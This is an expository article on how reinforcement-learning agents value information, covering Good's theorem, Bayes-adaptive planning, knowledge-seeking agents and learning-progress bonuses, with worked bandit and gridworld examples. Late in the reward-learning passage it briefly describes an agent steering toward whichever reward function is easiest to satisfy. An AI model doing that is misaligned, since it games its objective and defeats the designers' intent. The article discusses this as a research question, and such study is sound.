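# Agents that value what they learn: information gain, learning progress and reward learning in reinforcement learning

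## Reward, belief and what information is worth

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent tries to earn as much reward as possible over the whole run.

The agent usually starts out not knowing how its environment works, so it has to learn while it acts, and learning competes with collecting reward. Many agents treat information only as a means to later reward, but designers have also built agents that value learning directly. They add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, to the extrinsic reward that defines the task. The intrinsic reward might be a bonus for a surprising observation or for a large change in the agent's beliefs.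 Theorists have also described agents with no task reward, whose only goal is to reduce their uncertainty about the world. An agent that values learning will sometimes give up task reward in order to learn. What it learns may or may not bring enough later reward to make up for the loss, and judging this requires a way to measure the value of information.

### Agents, worlds and policies

In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) set up the problem with very few assumptions. The agent picks an action from a finite set, the environment returns an observation, and the exchange repeats. The sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment is the history. A policy is a rule that uses the history to give the agent's next action, or the probability of each action. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of each possible next observation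 for every history and action. Each such rule is called a world, and the agent is usually unsure which world it is in.

In the first example, each action picks one of several possibly biased coins and tosses it, and the observation is heads or tails. A world here is a list of biases, one per coin. The agent's actions don't affect how the coins land later, which keeps the problem easy. The other example is a dialogue, where an early message can shape every reply that follows.

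Lu and colleagues treat reward as a function of the history, the latest action and the latest observation, rather than as a signal from the environment. The distinction makes no practical difference with coins that pay out on heads, but it matters when an agent is unsure which function is correct.

A run's return is the sum of its rewards, and a policy's expected reward is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Many agents also discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the further off it is. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. An agent with a discount factor of 0 counts only the immediate reward, so it has no use for information, which can help only later, if at all.

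### Beliefs, bits and noise

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world before any evidence comes in. After each observation, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each world's probability by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the first toss lands heads. Heads is certain if the coin is two-headed and has a probability of one half if it is fair, so the odds become two to one in favour of the two-headed coin, whereas tails would have shown that the coin was fair.

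Entropy measures how widely a set of beliefs is spread. For probabilities p(w) over worlds w it is

−Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

in bits: one bit for two equally likely worlds, zero for certainty. Information gain measures how far an observation moves the beliefs. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new,

Σ new(w) log₂ [ new(w) / old(w) ],

which is zero if the beliefs stay put and positive otherwise. The order matters. With old and new swapped, the sum becomes infinite whenever the agent rules out a world it had previously allowed.

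With the doubtful coin, a head moves the agent's beliefs by 0.08 bits and a tail moves them by 1 bit. The agent expects heads three times in four, so a toss yields 0.31 bits on average. This equals the average fall in entropy, as it always does. On a single observation, however, the divergence and the fall in entropy can differ. An unexpected result may leave the agent less certain than before, so that entropy rises even though the divergence is positive.

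Observation cannot remove all uncertainty. Before the first toss, the agent's forecast (heads with probability three quarters) has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits come from not knowing which coin it is. The other 0.5 bits come from the randomness of the fair coin, whose toss has one bit of entropy, weighted by the one-half probability that the coin is fair. More tosses will identify the coin but won't make a fair coin predictable. Uncertainty that data can reduce is called epistemic, and uncertainty due to randomness is called aleatoric. A single measure of unpredictability combines the two, which causes many problems with learning bonuses.

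### What an observation is worth

Bits measure how much an agent's beliefs change, but a large change can be useless. Lu and colleagues draw a contrast with communication engineering, where the goal is to send as many bits as possible through a channel. For an agent seeking reward, bits are a means to that end, so the designer has to weigh what the agent gives up to get particular bits against what it gains from them. The value of information is the increase in expected reward from being able to act on an observation.

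A small bandit problem, named after the slot machine, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Murphy lists online advertising and clinical trials among the applications of bandits, with each advertisement or treatment as an arm to pull. Suppose the agent has one pull and two arms to choose from. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm either always pays 1 or never pays, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to its being the kind that pays. Given this prior, the agent takes the safe arm, because the unknown arm's expected payoff is only 0.3.

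Now suppose the agent can look inside the unknown arm before choosing, without giving up any reward. With probability 0.3 it finds a reward of 1 and takes it. Otherwise it takes 0.5 from the safe arm. Its average reward is 0.65, compared with 0.5 without looking, so the look is worth 0.15. The look also yields 0.88 bits of information, the entropy of a belief split 0.3 to 0.7. If the safe arm gave 0.9, the look would still yield 0.88 bits but would be worth only 0.03. If the safe arm gave 1, the look would be worth nothing, because nothing the agent could find would be better than the safe arm.

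*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the idea to a whole history. It takes the best expected return available from the agent's current position, given all it has learned, and subtracts the best expected return available from the same position given only its initial beliefs. An agent watching television may learn new facts that leave this difference at zero. Exploring an empty section of a maze earns no reward, but it has positive value because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search.

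### Good's theorem

The free look could not have hurt the agent, and in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds quite generally. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility (here, expected reward), free information never lowers its expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's three-page note and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the relevant evidence to one based only on who the jockey is, if each correctly reflects the evidence behind it. Good replied that the bettor who uses more evidence expects to do at least as well.

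The proof compares summing before taking a maximum with summing afterwards. For each action and each possible result of the experiment, it multiplies the probability of the result by the expected utility of the action given that result. An agent that decides now must choose one action for all results, so it sums the products for each action and takes the largest total. An agent that waits can take the largest product for each result and sum those. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because the agent that waits could always ignore the result and take the action it would have chosen without it. In the example, the safe arm contributes 0.15 if the unknown arm pays and 0.35 if it is empty, while the unknown arm contributes 0.3 and 0. Deciding now gives 0.5, the larger of the totals 0.5 and 0.3. Waiting gives 0.3 + 0.35, which is the 0.65 found above. The gain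 is zero only if one action is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the same fact as a graph. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had drawn a similar one in an unpublished note of the 1920s. For the two arms, such a graph plots expected reward on one pull against p, the probability that the unknown arm pays. An uninformed agent gets the larger of 0.5 and p, so its line is flat until p = 0.5 and then rises. An agent with a free look gets 0.5 + 0.5p, a straight line joining the two ends of the first. The straight line is higher except at the ends, where the agent is already certain. The gap between the lines is the value of the look, which is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25.

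The conditions are stricter than the slogan "free information never hurts" suggests. Skyrms spells them out:

- The experiment must cost nothing.
- Performing it must not alter the state of the world in any way that matters, or the actions open to the agent afterwards. His counterexample is a comedy routine in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
- The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. A prisoner who expects the captor to tamper with his reasoning has grounds to refuse evidence, and so has a compulsive loser who knows he will act against his own interest.

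Good's theorem has other exceptions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophical essay, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first find out for free who the villain is. This true information is unwelcome because it would spoil the novel, which is the better book. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which rates an action both by what it would cause and by what it would be evidence for. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, whose evidence does not determine a single probability.

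For a reinforcement learner, the most restrictive condition is that the experiment be free, because gathering information takes a time step that the agent could have used to collect reward.

### Planning through one's own learning

An agent has to determine when information is worth the reward it gives up to get it. The exact method counts the agent's beliefs as part of the state it plans over, an idea that dates from work on control theory around 1960.

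Start from a Markov decision process, the field's standard model, in which the environment is always in some state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent does not know the rules, that is, which states follow which and with what reward. A Bayes-adaptive decision process pairs each state with a belief about those rules. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, sets out how the pair evolves. The chance of reaching a given next state is its chance in each possible world, averaged according to the belief. Once the agent sees where it has arrived, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief, with no further randomness. The agent may not know the rules of the original process, but it knows the rules of this enlarged one exactly, and it can plan there in the ordinary way. The value V of state s with belief b satisfies

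V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ × average of V(s′, b′) ],

where R is the expected reward of the action under the belief, γ is the discount factor, and the average runs over the possible next states with the beliefs that go with them. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal.

No term in this equation rewards information itself. An observation is valuable only to the extent that the agent can collect more reward with the resulting belief, b′, than without it. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the Bayes-optimal agent does not value reducing uncertainty for its own sake. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that optimal exploration therefore leaves uncertainty about irrelevant parts of the environment unresolved. Exploration and exploitation become a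 single problem of maximising reward.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed. A neighbouring bush has a one-in-ten chance of holding better food, but crossing to look reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5 units. If the discount factor is high enough, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes to look and returns permanently if the bush is bare. If the discount factor is low, it stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush has better food, so optimal exploration can leave an agent permanently wrong about its world.

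### The two arms, worked through

Without the free look, the agent can learn about the unknown arm only by pulling it. It has a fixed number of pulls and does not discount future rewards. One pull settles permanently whether the arm pays, so the agent is always in one of three belief states. It is certain that the arm pays, certain that it is empty, or still gives it a 0.3 probability of paying. Working backwards from the last pull gives the expected reward from each pull to the end, assuming the agent plays optimally after that pull.

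| Pulls left | Certain it pays | Certain it is empty | Untried, pull safe arm now | Untried, pull unknown arm now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With three pulls, trying the unknown arm first earns a total of 3 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, the first pull earns nothing and the agent switches to the safe arm, which earns 0.5 on each of the remaining two. The average total is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, compared with 1.5 from using the safe arm throughout, so the agent should try the unknown arm. With two pulls, the average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 1.0 from the safe arm, so the agent should use the safe arm for both.

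Trying the unknown arm gives up 0.2 in expected reward on that pull, because the unknown arm offers 0.3 and the safe arm 0.5. Each later pull then gains 0.15 in expectation, the same as the value of the free look. The total gain exceeds the loss only if at least two pulls remain after the trial, which explains the switch.

An agent that knew from the start which kind of arm it faced would average 1.95 over three pulls, 0.35 more than any policy can average without that knowledge. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more everyday example of a driver on an unfamiliar racetrack who brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery it is, which slows the first run.

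In seven runs out of ten, the three-pull trial leaves the agent with 1.0, when the safe arm would have given it 1.5. The trial is still the right choice because the other three runs yield 3 each. A disappointing result is therefore poor evidence that an agent overvalues information.

### Shortcuts, and a bonus per bit

Agents can solve the Bayes-adaptive process only in toy problems. If they could solve it more generally, there would be little reason to add a learning bonus to the reward. Amin and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the number of distinct combinations of state and belief at depth d is 4 to the power d, or more than a million at ten steps. *EUBRL* (2025) calls exact planning of this kind "typically intractable", so agents have to approximate it.

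The approximations tend to value learning incorrectly. One that *EUBRL* describes holds the belief fixed while planning, acts, updates the belief, and plans again. In the two-arm example, this agent values the unknown arm at 0.3 and the safe arm at 0.5, so at any horizon it always pulls the safe arm, which teaches it nothing. Over 100 pulls it earns 50, while an agent that tries the unknown arm once first averages 64.65. Thompson sampling, which *Knowledge is reward* (2021) gives as another simple option, draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. Until it has tried the unknown arm, it picks that arm with probability 0.3 on each pull, even on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns.

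A third approach, from Richard Dearden and colleagues, adds to each action's expected value an estimate of what the agent would gain by learning the action's true value. This gain is measured in reward, so it is zero when nothing the agent might learn would change its choice. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method looks only one step ahead and so can miss much of what an action would reveal.

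A bonus for learning is cruder and more popular. Lidayan and colleagues say it is popular because common reinforcement-learning algorithms don't account for the value of information on their own. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that once the state includes the agent's belief, such a bonus can be written as an intrinsic reward that depends on that belief.

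The two-arm agent can also be given a bonus of β for every bit it learns. The bonus weight β sets how much extrinsic reward one unit of intrinsic reward is worth to the agent. Pulling the unknown arm moves its beliefs by 1.74 bits if the arm gives a reward and by 0.51 bits if it is empty, or 0.88 bits on average. With two pulls left, the agent now compares 0.95 + 0.88β for the trial with 1.0 for the safe arm. If β is above about 0.057, it chooses the trial, even though this lowers its expected extrinsic reward by 0.05.

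With three pulls the same bonus does no harm, since the trial was the right choice anyway. With one pull left, the information is worth exactly nothing, as there is no later pull on which to use it, yet the bonus still pays 0.88β. Above a β of about 0.23 the agent will spend its last pull on the unknown arm and give up 0.2 of expected reward for an answer it cannot use. The bonus depends on how far the beliefs move, while the value of the movement depends on the pulls that remain and on what the safe arm pays. A fixed β can match that value in one situation and be badly out in the next. (Lidayan and colleagues also construct bonuses that provably leave the optimal behaviour unchanged, which a flat payment per bit does not.)

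Giving up reward to learn can therefore mean two different things. The three-pull agent gives up 0.2 now and expects 0.3 more later, so it is maximising reward and would behave this way without a bonus. The two-pull agent with the bonus gives up the same 0.2 but expects only 0.15 back, so it expects to lose reward overall. Both agents first pull the unknown arm, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the agent's beliefs, how many pulls it has left, and what it could have earned otherwise.

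The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows what counts as reward. It did not know how much reward the unknown arm would give, but it could recognise reward when it received it. An agent can also be unsure which reward function is the right one, like a household robot that has to work out from its owner's remarks whether speed matters more than quiet. Good's theorem provides less assurance for this second kind of learning, because it requires that making an observation not change what the agent is trying to learn. If the agent's own actions help determine which reward function it ends up with, it can steer towards whichever is easiest to satisfy, and may end up with less reward according to every reward function it initially considered.

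## Information gain as the goal: knowledge-seeking agents

If an agent receives a bonus for each bit of information it gains, removing its task reward makes it a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to reduce its uncertainty about the world. It doesn't have to trade off exploring against exploiting, because it has no task reward to exploit. Its behavior depends on exactly how learning is measured, and measures that agree in predictable worlds can differ widely in random ones.

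### The expected gain from an action

Before acting, the agent doesn't know which observation will follow, so it has to choose by the information gain it expects on average. Let P_w(o) be the probability of observation o in world w, given the action. Averaging over worlds according to the agent's beliefs gives its mixed prediction,

M(o) = Σ_w old(w) P_w(o).

The expected information gain is the divergence from old beliefs to new, averaged over observations:

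Σ_o M(o) Σ_w new(w) log₂ [ new(w) / old(w) ].

Bayes' rule sets new(w) equal to old(w) P_w(o) / M(o). Substituting this cancels the M(o) in front and turns the ratio of beliefs inside the logarithm into a ratio of predictions, which leaves

Σ_w old(w) × Σ_o P_w(o) log₂ [ P_w(o) / M(o) ].

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between one world's predictions and the mixed prediction. An action is therefore informative to the extent that the worlds the agent still considers possible predict different outcomes for it. Aslanides (2016) derives the same formula from the fall in entropy in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis with accompanying software. The result assumes exact Bayesian updating, a condition that *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) also states.

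For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the divergence from the mixed prediction is 0.21 bits if the coin is fair and 0.42 bits if it is two-headed. These average to the 0.31 bits found earlier.

Splitting the logarithm gives a third version of the formula, in which expected information gain is the entropy of the mixed prediction minus the average entropy of the individual worlds' predictions. For the coin, this is 0.81 − 0.5. The subtracted term is the noise, so a measure that omits it counts noise as information to be gained.

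### An agent without a teacher

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced knowledge-seeking agents as a response to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computable world and gives simpler worlds more prior weight. It needs a teacher to define its rewards, and it can settle permanently into suboptimal behaviour. Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole world optimally. He proved that the value of the agent's policy, measured by this goal, converges to the best possible value for a class of rules about how far ahead the agent plans.

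The early knowledge-seeking agents score an observation o by how improbable it was under the mixed prediction M. The Shannon agent receives −log₂ M(o), and the Square agent receives −M(o). Both scores rise as the observation gets less probable, but the Square agent's score never exceeds zero. An observation with a probability of one in a million gives the Shannon agent about 20 bits, against about 10 bits for one in a thousand, while the Square agent's scores for the two differ by less than 0.001. On average, the Shannon agent's score is the entropy of the mixed prediction.

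Both scores make sense if every world is deterministic. Each world then assigns probability 1 to a single observation, so the noise term is zero and predictive entropy equals expected information gain. The agent can be uncertain about what it will observe only because it doesn't know which world it is in. In a random world, it can also be uncertain because the observations themselves are random, and neither score separates these two sources of uncertainty.

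The third agent, the Kullback-Leibler agent, is meant for random worlds. Its reward is the information gain, which Aslanides's thesis defines as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This fall has the same average as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it leads to the same plans.

### Two buttons

Suppose there are two possible worlds, equally likely, and two buttons. Button A shows the result of a fair coin flip in both worlds. Button B always shows 0 in one world and always shows 1 in the other. The agent's forecast for either button is an even split between two results, so predictive entropy is 1 bit for both. The expected scores per press are:

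| Agent | Button A, any press | Button B, first press | Button B, later presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing by pressing A, because A's possible outcomes have the same probabilities in both worlds. It learns which world it is in by pressing B once, and further presses of B teach it nothing more.

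With ten presses, the Shannon agent expects 10 bits from pressing A every time, and also 10 bits from pressing B once and A nine times. It is therefore indifferent to finding out which world it is in. If A rolls a four-sided die instead of flipping a coin, each press of A is worth 2 bits to the Shannon agent, so it never presses B. The Square agent makes the same choice, since A now scores −0.25. The Kullback-Leibler agent presses B once in either case, and if it discounts the future at all, it presses B first.

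*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that maximizes entropy can choose an uninformative action even when its observations contain no noise. The paper models worlds as programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than one. In its example, one action would distinguish two worlds but produces an observation only one time in ten. The other action produces the same observation in both worlds, half the time. The entropy formula gives 0.43 for the informative action and 0.5 for the useless one, so the agent picks the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one corrects the error.

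### What the 2013 agent provably learns

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined the Kullback-Leibler agent for any countable set of random worlds and any prior over them. They focused on the set of all computable random worlds, with a prior that favours simple ones. They proved that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, does not count noise as information, and avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

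The first result is stronger than what holds for a reward-seeking Bayesian agent. As Leike and Hutter explain, an agent with such a prior eventually learns the value of its own policy but generally not the results of actions it never tries. An agent that always pulls the safe arm learns that arm's reward but may stay wrong about the other arm's. For the Kullback-Leibler agent, trying an untried action has positive expected information gain as long as the action's results differ between the worlds the agent considers possible.

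An agent can learn to predict accurately without identifying the true world. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No evidence available before Tuesday can rule it out, and there is always another such hypothesis with a later date. The agent's beliefs may therefore never settle on a single world.

The agent avoids traps because a trap cuts off future learning. Suppose it can press three buttons that each give 1 bit of information, or walk through a door into a room that also holds 1 bit but that it can't leave. It can get all 4 bits if it presses the buttons first, but only 1 if it starts with the door, so it leaves the door until last. It then goes in, because it has nothing left to learn outside. The agent only delays like this if it foresees the trap. If it assigns a negligible probability to the room being sealed,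 it has no reason to stay away.

These results assume that the agent has unlimited computation and that its prior gives the true world a nonzero probability. Leike and Hutter showed that, for a finite planning horizon, a program can approximate a near-optimal knowledge-seeking policy by producing a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one. In general, nobody running the program can tell when it has settled.

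### Tests in a gridworld

Aslanides built small versions of these agents and ran them in a 10-by-10 grid maze. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spends there. Each agent planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 simulated futures, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs.

In a test called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting position produced random observations from a large set. Any particular observation was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. The Kullback-Leibler agent explored the maze normally, since nothing the tile displayed could change its beliefs. Aslanides designed the tile to trap the other two, so the test shows that the failure can happen but says little about how common it is. (Deep-learning researchers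 know a similar failure as the noisy-TV problem.)

The next experiment had only the random dispenser, with no special noise tile. It used two models of the maze. With the location model, the agent knows the layout and is unsure only where the dispenser is. With the Dirichlet model, it has separate beliefs about each tile, so it learns nothing about the other tiles from finding one dispenser. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, with one standard deviation.

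| Agent | Location model | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The Kullback-Leibler agent visits the most tiles with both models, but its lead with the location model is weak evidence that it learns better. Under that model, an agent that has found the dispenser has nothing left to learn, even if it hasn't visited every tile. The Kullback-Leibler agent then values every action at zero and moves at random, which happens to take it over new tiles. The other two agents stay at the dispenser, because its random rewards are the only noise left.

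The Dirichlet model is a fairer test, because each unvisited tile still holds information. Even here, some of the Shannon agent's deficit may come from the planning software, which must be given the largest score an agent can get. The Shannon score has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily. He suspects this led the agent to seek very improbable observations.

Another result casts some doubt on the planner. With the location model, the Square and Shannon agents earned more task reward than an agent that tried to maximise it, given the same prior and planning budget. They did well because their attraction to noise kept them at the dispenser, but that doesn't explain why the reward-seeking agent did so much worse, since in theory its average should be at least as high. Giving it more planning samples made little difference, and Aslanides left the question open. The exact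 percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the failure in the noise test, which the theory also predicts.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter using the same software, followed one run of the Kullback-Leibler agent for longer. The agent found the dispenser early, but at step 172 it was ignoring it and exploring elsewhere. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit slightly sharpened its estimate of what the tile might do.

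### Planning for information over many steps

An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss much of what there is to learn. Suppose it has two steps, and can either toss the doubtful coin twice or walk down an empty corridor and press button B. The first toss yields 0.31 bits on average and the first step down the corridor yields nothing, so a short-sighted agent tosses the coin. But two tosses yield only 0.55 bits on average, while walking down the corridor and pressing the button yields 1 bit.

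Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how to plan for information properly. Let g(h, a) be the expected information gain from action a after history h. With τ steps left, the value of the action is

q_τ(h, a) = g(h, a) + average over observations of [ best q_{τ−1} at the next history ],

where the value with no steps left is zero. The agent works backwards from its last step and always takes the action with the highest value. The recursion has the same shape as the one for reward in a Bayes-adaptive process, with expected information gain in place of expected reward.

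Divergences between successive beliefs add up in expectation, so the expected gain from two steps is the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second. After particular observations, they need not add up. For example, an agent might think a coin equally likely to land heads three times in four or one time in four. A head moves its beliefs by 0.19 bits, and a following tail moves them back by 0.21 bits. The steps total 0.40 bits, although the agent ends with the beliefs it started with. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout, while the divergence from the starting beliefs went up and down. An agent's running total of divergences can therefore overstate how much it has learned.

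Exact planning also quickly becomes impractical as the agent looks further ahead. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of actions times the number of observations. With five actions and sixteen observations, looking six steps ahead means considering about 260 billion sequences.

For worlds with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues proposed holding the beliefs fixed while planning, the same shortcut that made the reward-seeking agent ignore the unknown arm. The shortcut does less harm here because the reward is the current expected information gain from each action, which already favours exploration. But the agent can overestimate how much it will learn from repeating an action. In the two-button world, it would plan on gaining 1 bit from every press of button B until it actually pressed B and updated its beliefs. Sun and colleagues proved that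 this error shrinks as the agent gathers data, and that it becomes negligible relative to the true value if every state can be reached from every other.

In larger problems, information gain is also hard to compute, because the agent has to maintain beliefs over something like all the possible settings of a neural network. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) concludes that information gain is theoretically powerful but still hard to estimate efficiently and use in difficult tasks.

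### Running out of things to learn

The two-button world contains 1 bit of information, however long the agent stays there. More generally, the expected gains over a lifetime cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior, because each expected gain is an expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and entropy cannot go below zero. With the location model, if all 100 tiles are equally likely to hold the dispenser, the total is at most about 6.6 bits. Noise has no such limit, so a coin can supply the Shannon agent with 1 bit per flip forever.

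Because the total expected information gain is finite, the expected gain still available must approach zero over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this to show that when an agent explores for information in order to achieve optimal reward, its probability of exploring falls to zero.

The limit depends on the prior having finite entropy, but a prior spread thinly enough over infinitely many worlds has infinite entropy. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent learns less from each flip than from the one before, but the expected total information gain grows with the logarithm of the number of flips and never levels off. Discounting future gains makes the total finite here, but not in every case. Sun and colleagues construct a world where ever more informative actions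 become available so quickly that even the discounted total is infinite.

### What the goal leaves out

None of these scores includes task reward. The agent can still learn from observing a reward, but rewards of 100 and 1 are equally valuable to it if it is equally unsure about them. In the survey's maze, an agent standing on the dispenser from step 172 to step 440 would have expected to collect about 20,000 in reward. The Kullback-Leibler agent spent those steps exploring and received a penalty of 1 for each empty tile it crossed.

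Aslanides counts the absence of reward as an advantage because the designer does not have to invent a reward function, and because knowledge is objective once the set of worlds and the prior are fixed. But the choice of worlds and prior matters a lot. Changing the model of the maze raised the Kullback-Leibler agent's score from 77% to 99%, with the goal unchanged. An agent also gains nothing by discovering a fact that its model cannot represent. The designer therefore still decides what is worth learning, though less visibly than by writing a reward function.

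*Exploration Potential* (2016) argues instead that exploration should concentrate on the parts of the world where reward is high. It proposes a measure similar to information gain but based on the agent's uncertainty about the value of the best policies, so facts that don't affect reward don't count.

In the two-arm problem, an agent that values only information can explore well and still earn much less reward than it could have. With three pulls left, the Kullback-Leibler agent tries the unknown arm first, as the reward-maximising agent does, and learns everything there is to know. It then has no reason to prefer either arm. If it picks at random for the last two pulls, its total reward averages 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the reward-maximising agent, which uses what it learned, and 1.5 for an agent that never explores.

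## Learning progress, and how it differs from surprise

Information gain is hard to compute when an agent's model of the world is a neural network that predicts camera images. Prediction error, the difference between the network's forecast and what the agent then observes, is easy to compute, and researchers have used it as an intrinsic reward since 1990. A large error may mean that the agent has something to learn or that it is watching noise. Learning progress, the fall in error when the agent updates its model, can distinguish these cases without explicit beliefs about worlds.

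### Error, progress and compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed both rewards. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts that his 1990 agent received a reward proportional to its predictor's error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In 1991 he rewarded the improvement instead. In the simplest version, the agent makes a forecast, sees the outcome, updates its model, and checks how well the updated model would have forecast the same outcome. If the errors before and after the update are e_old and e_new, the two rewards are

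prediction error: e_old

learning progress: e_old − e_new.

Compression progress extends the idea from the latest observation to the whole history. A model that predicts well can also store data compactly, by giving short codes to the observations it expects. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store the history h. When an update turns p_old into p_new, the reward is the number of bits saved,

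C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Schmidhuber stresses that both compressors must work on the same history. Otherwise the difference would partly reflect new data rather than a better model.

Suppose an agent can watch one of three sources, each of which shows a 0 or a 1 at every step. One is a clock whose rhythm the agent already knows, one is random static, and one is a pattern the agent has started to learn. The agent's error is the average number of bits it needs to encode each symbol, and one update lowers its error on the pattern from 0.8 to 0.5.

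| Source | Error before | Error after | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward | Bits saved on 100 stored symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30 |

An agent that seeks prediction error watches the static, while an agent that seeks either kind of progress watches the pattern. If the pattern's error then stays at 0.5 because the rest is noise, progress drops to zero and the agent has no reason to keep watching it. Schmidhuber makes the same point with a dark room, which is perfectly predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is perfectly unpredictable. Neither lets the agent compress its history any further.

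Learning progress and compression progress differ when an update improves one forecast and worsens another. Suppose the update that helps with the pattern also makes the model worse at predicting the clock, adding 0.1 bits to each of 200 stored clock symbols. Learning progress on the latest pattern symbol is still 0.3 bits, but compression progress falls from 30 bits to 10.

### The noisy television

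An agent that seeks prediction error will stay with a source of noise that it can never learn to predict. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Better learning doesn't help, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains. If the error is measured as surprise, the Shannon agent's score, even a perfect model's average error equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks the most random outcomes it can find. A weak model or a restricted view of the environment can have the same effect in a world with no real randomness.

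They tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents that sought only this reward never found it. Agents with an added bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably.

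The team saw no such trap in the video games they tried. One version of their agent never saw the score during training but outscored a random player in 75% of 48 Atari games. The team suggests that designers arrange games so that seeking novelty leads players through the task. The games were therefore a poor test of how the reward behaves around noise.

One way to avoid noise is to ignore anything the agent can't affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict every pixel, so its prediction error stays high even though the leaves don't matter to it. The paper proposes training a network to infer which action the agent took from two successive observations. The features that help with this task describe what the agent controls, so measuring prediction error on those features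 keeps the leaves from adding to it.

This remedy fails when the television has a remote control. The picture changes when the agent presses the button, so the features that reveal the agent's action include the picture, but the next picture is still random. The agent can also produce noise wherever it can press the button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the television with a remote as the case that exposed the weakness of such features. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that agents are likewise drawn to a random display in an alarm environment.

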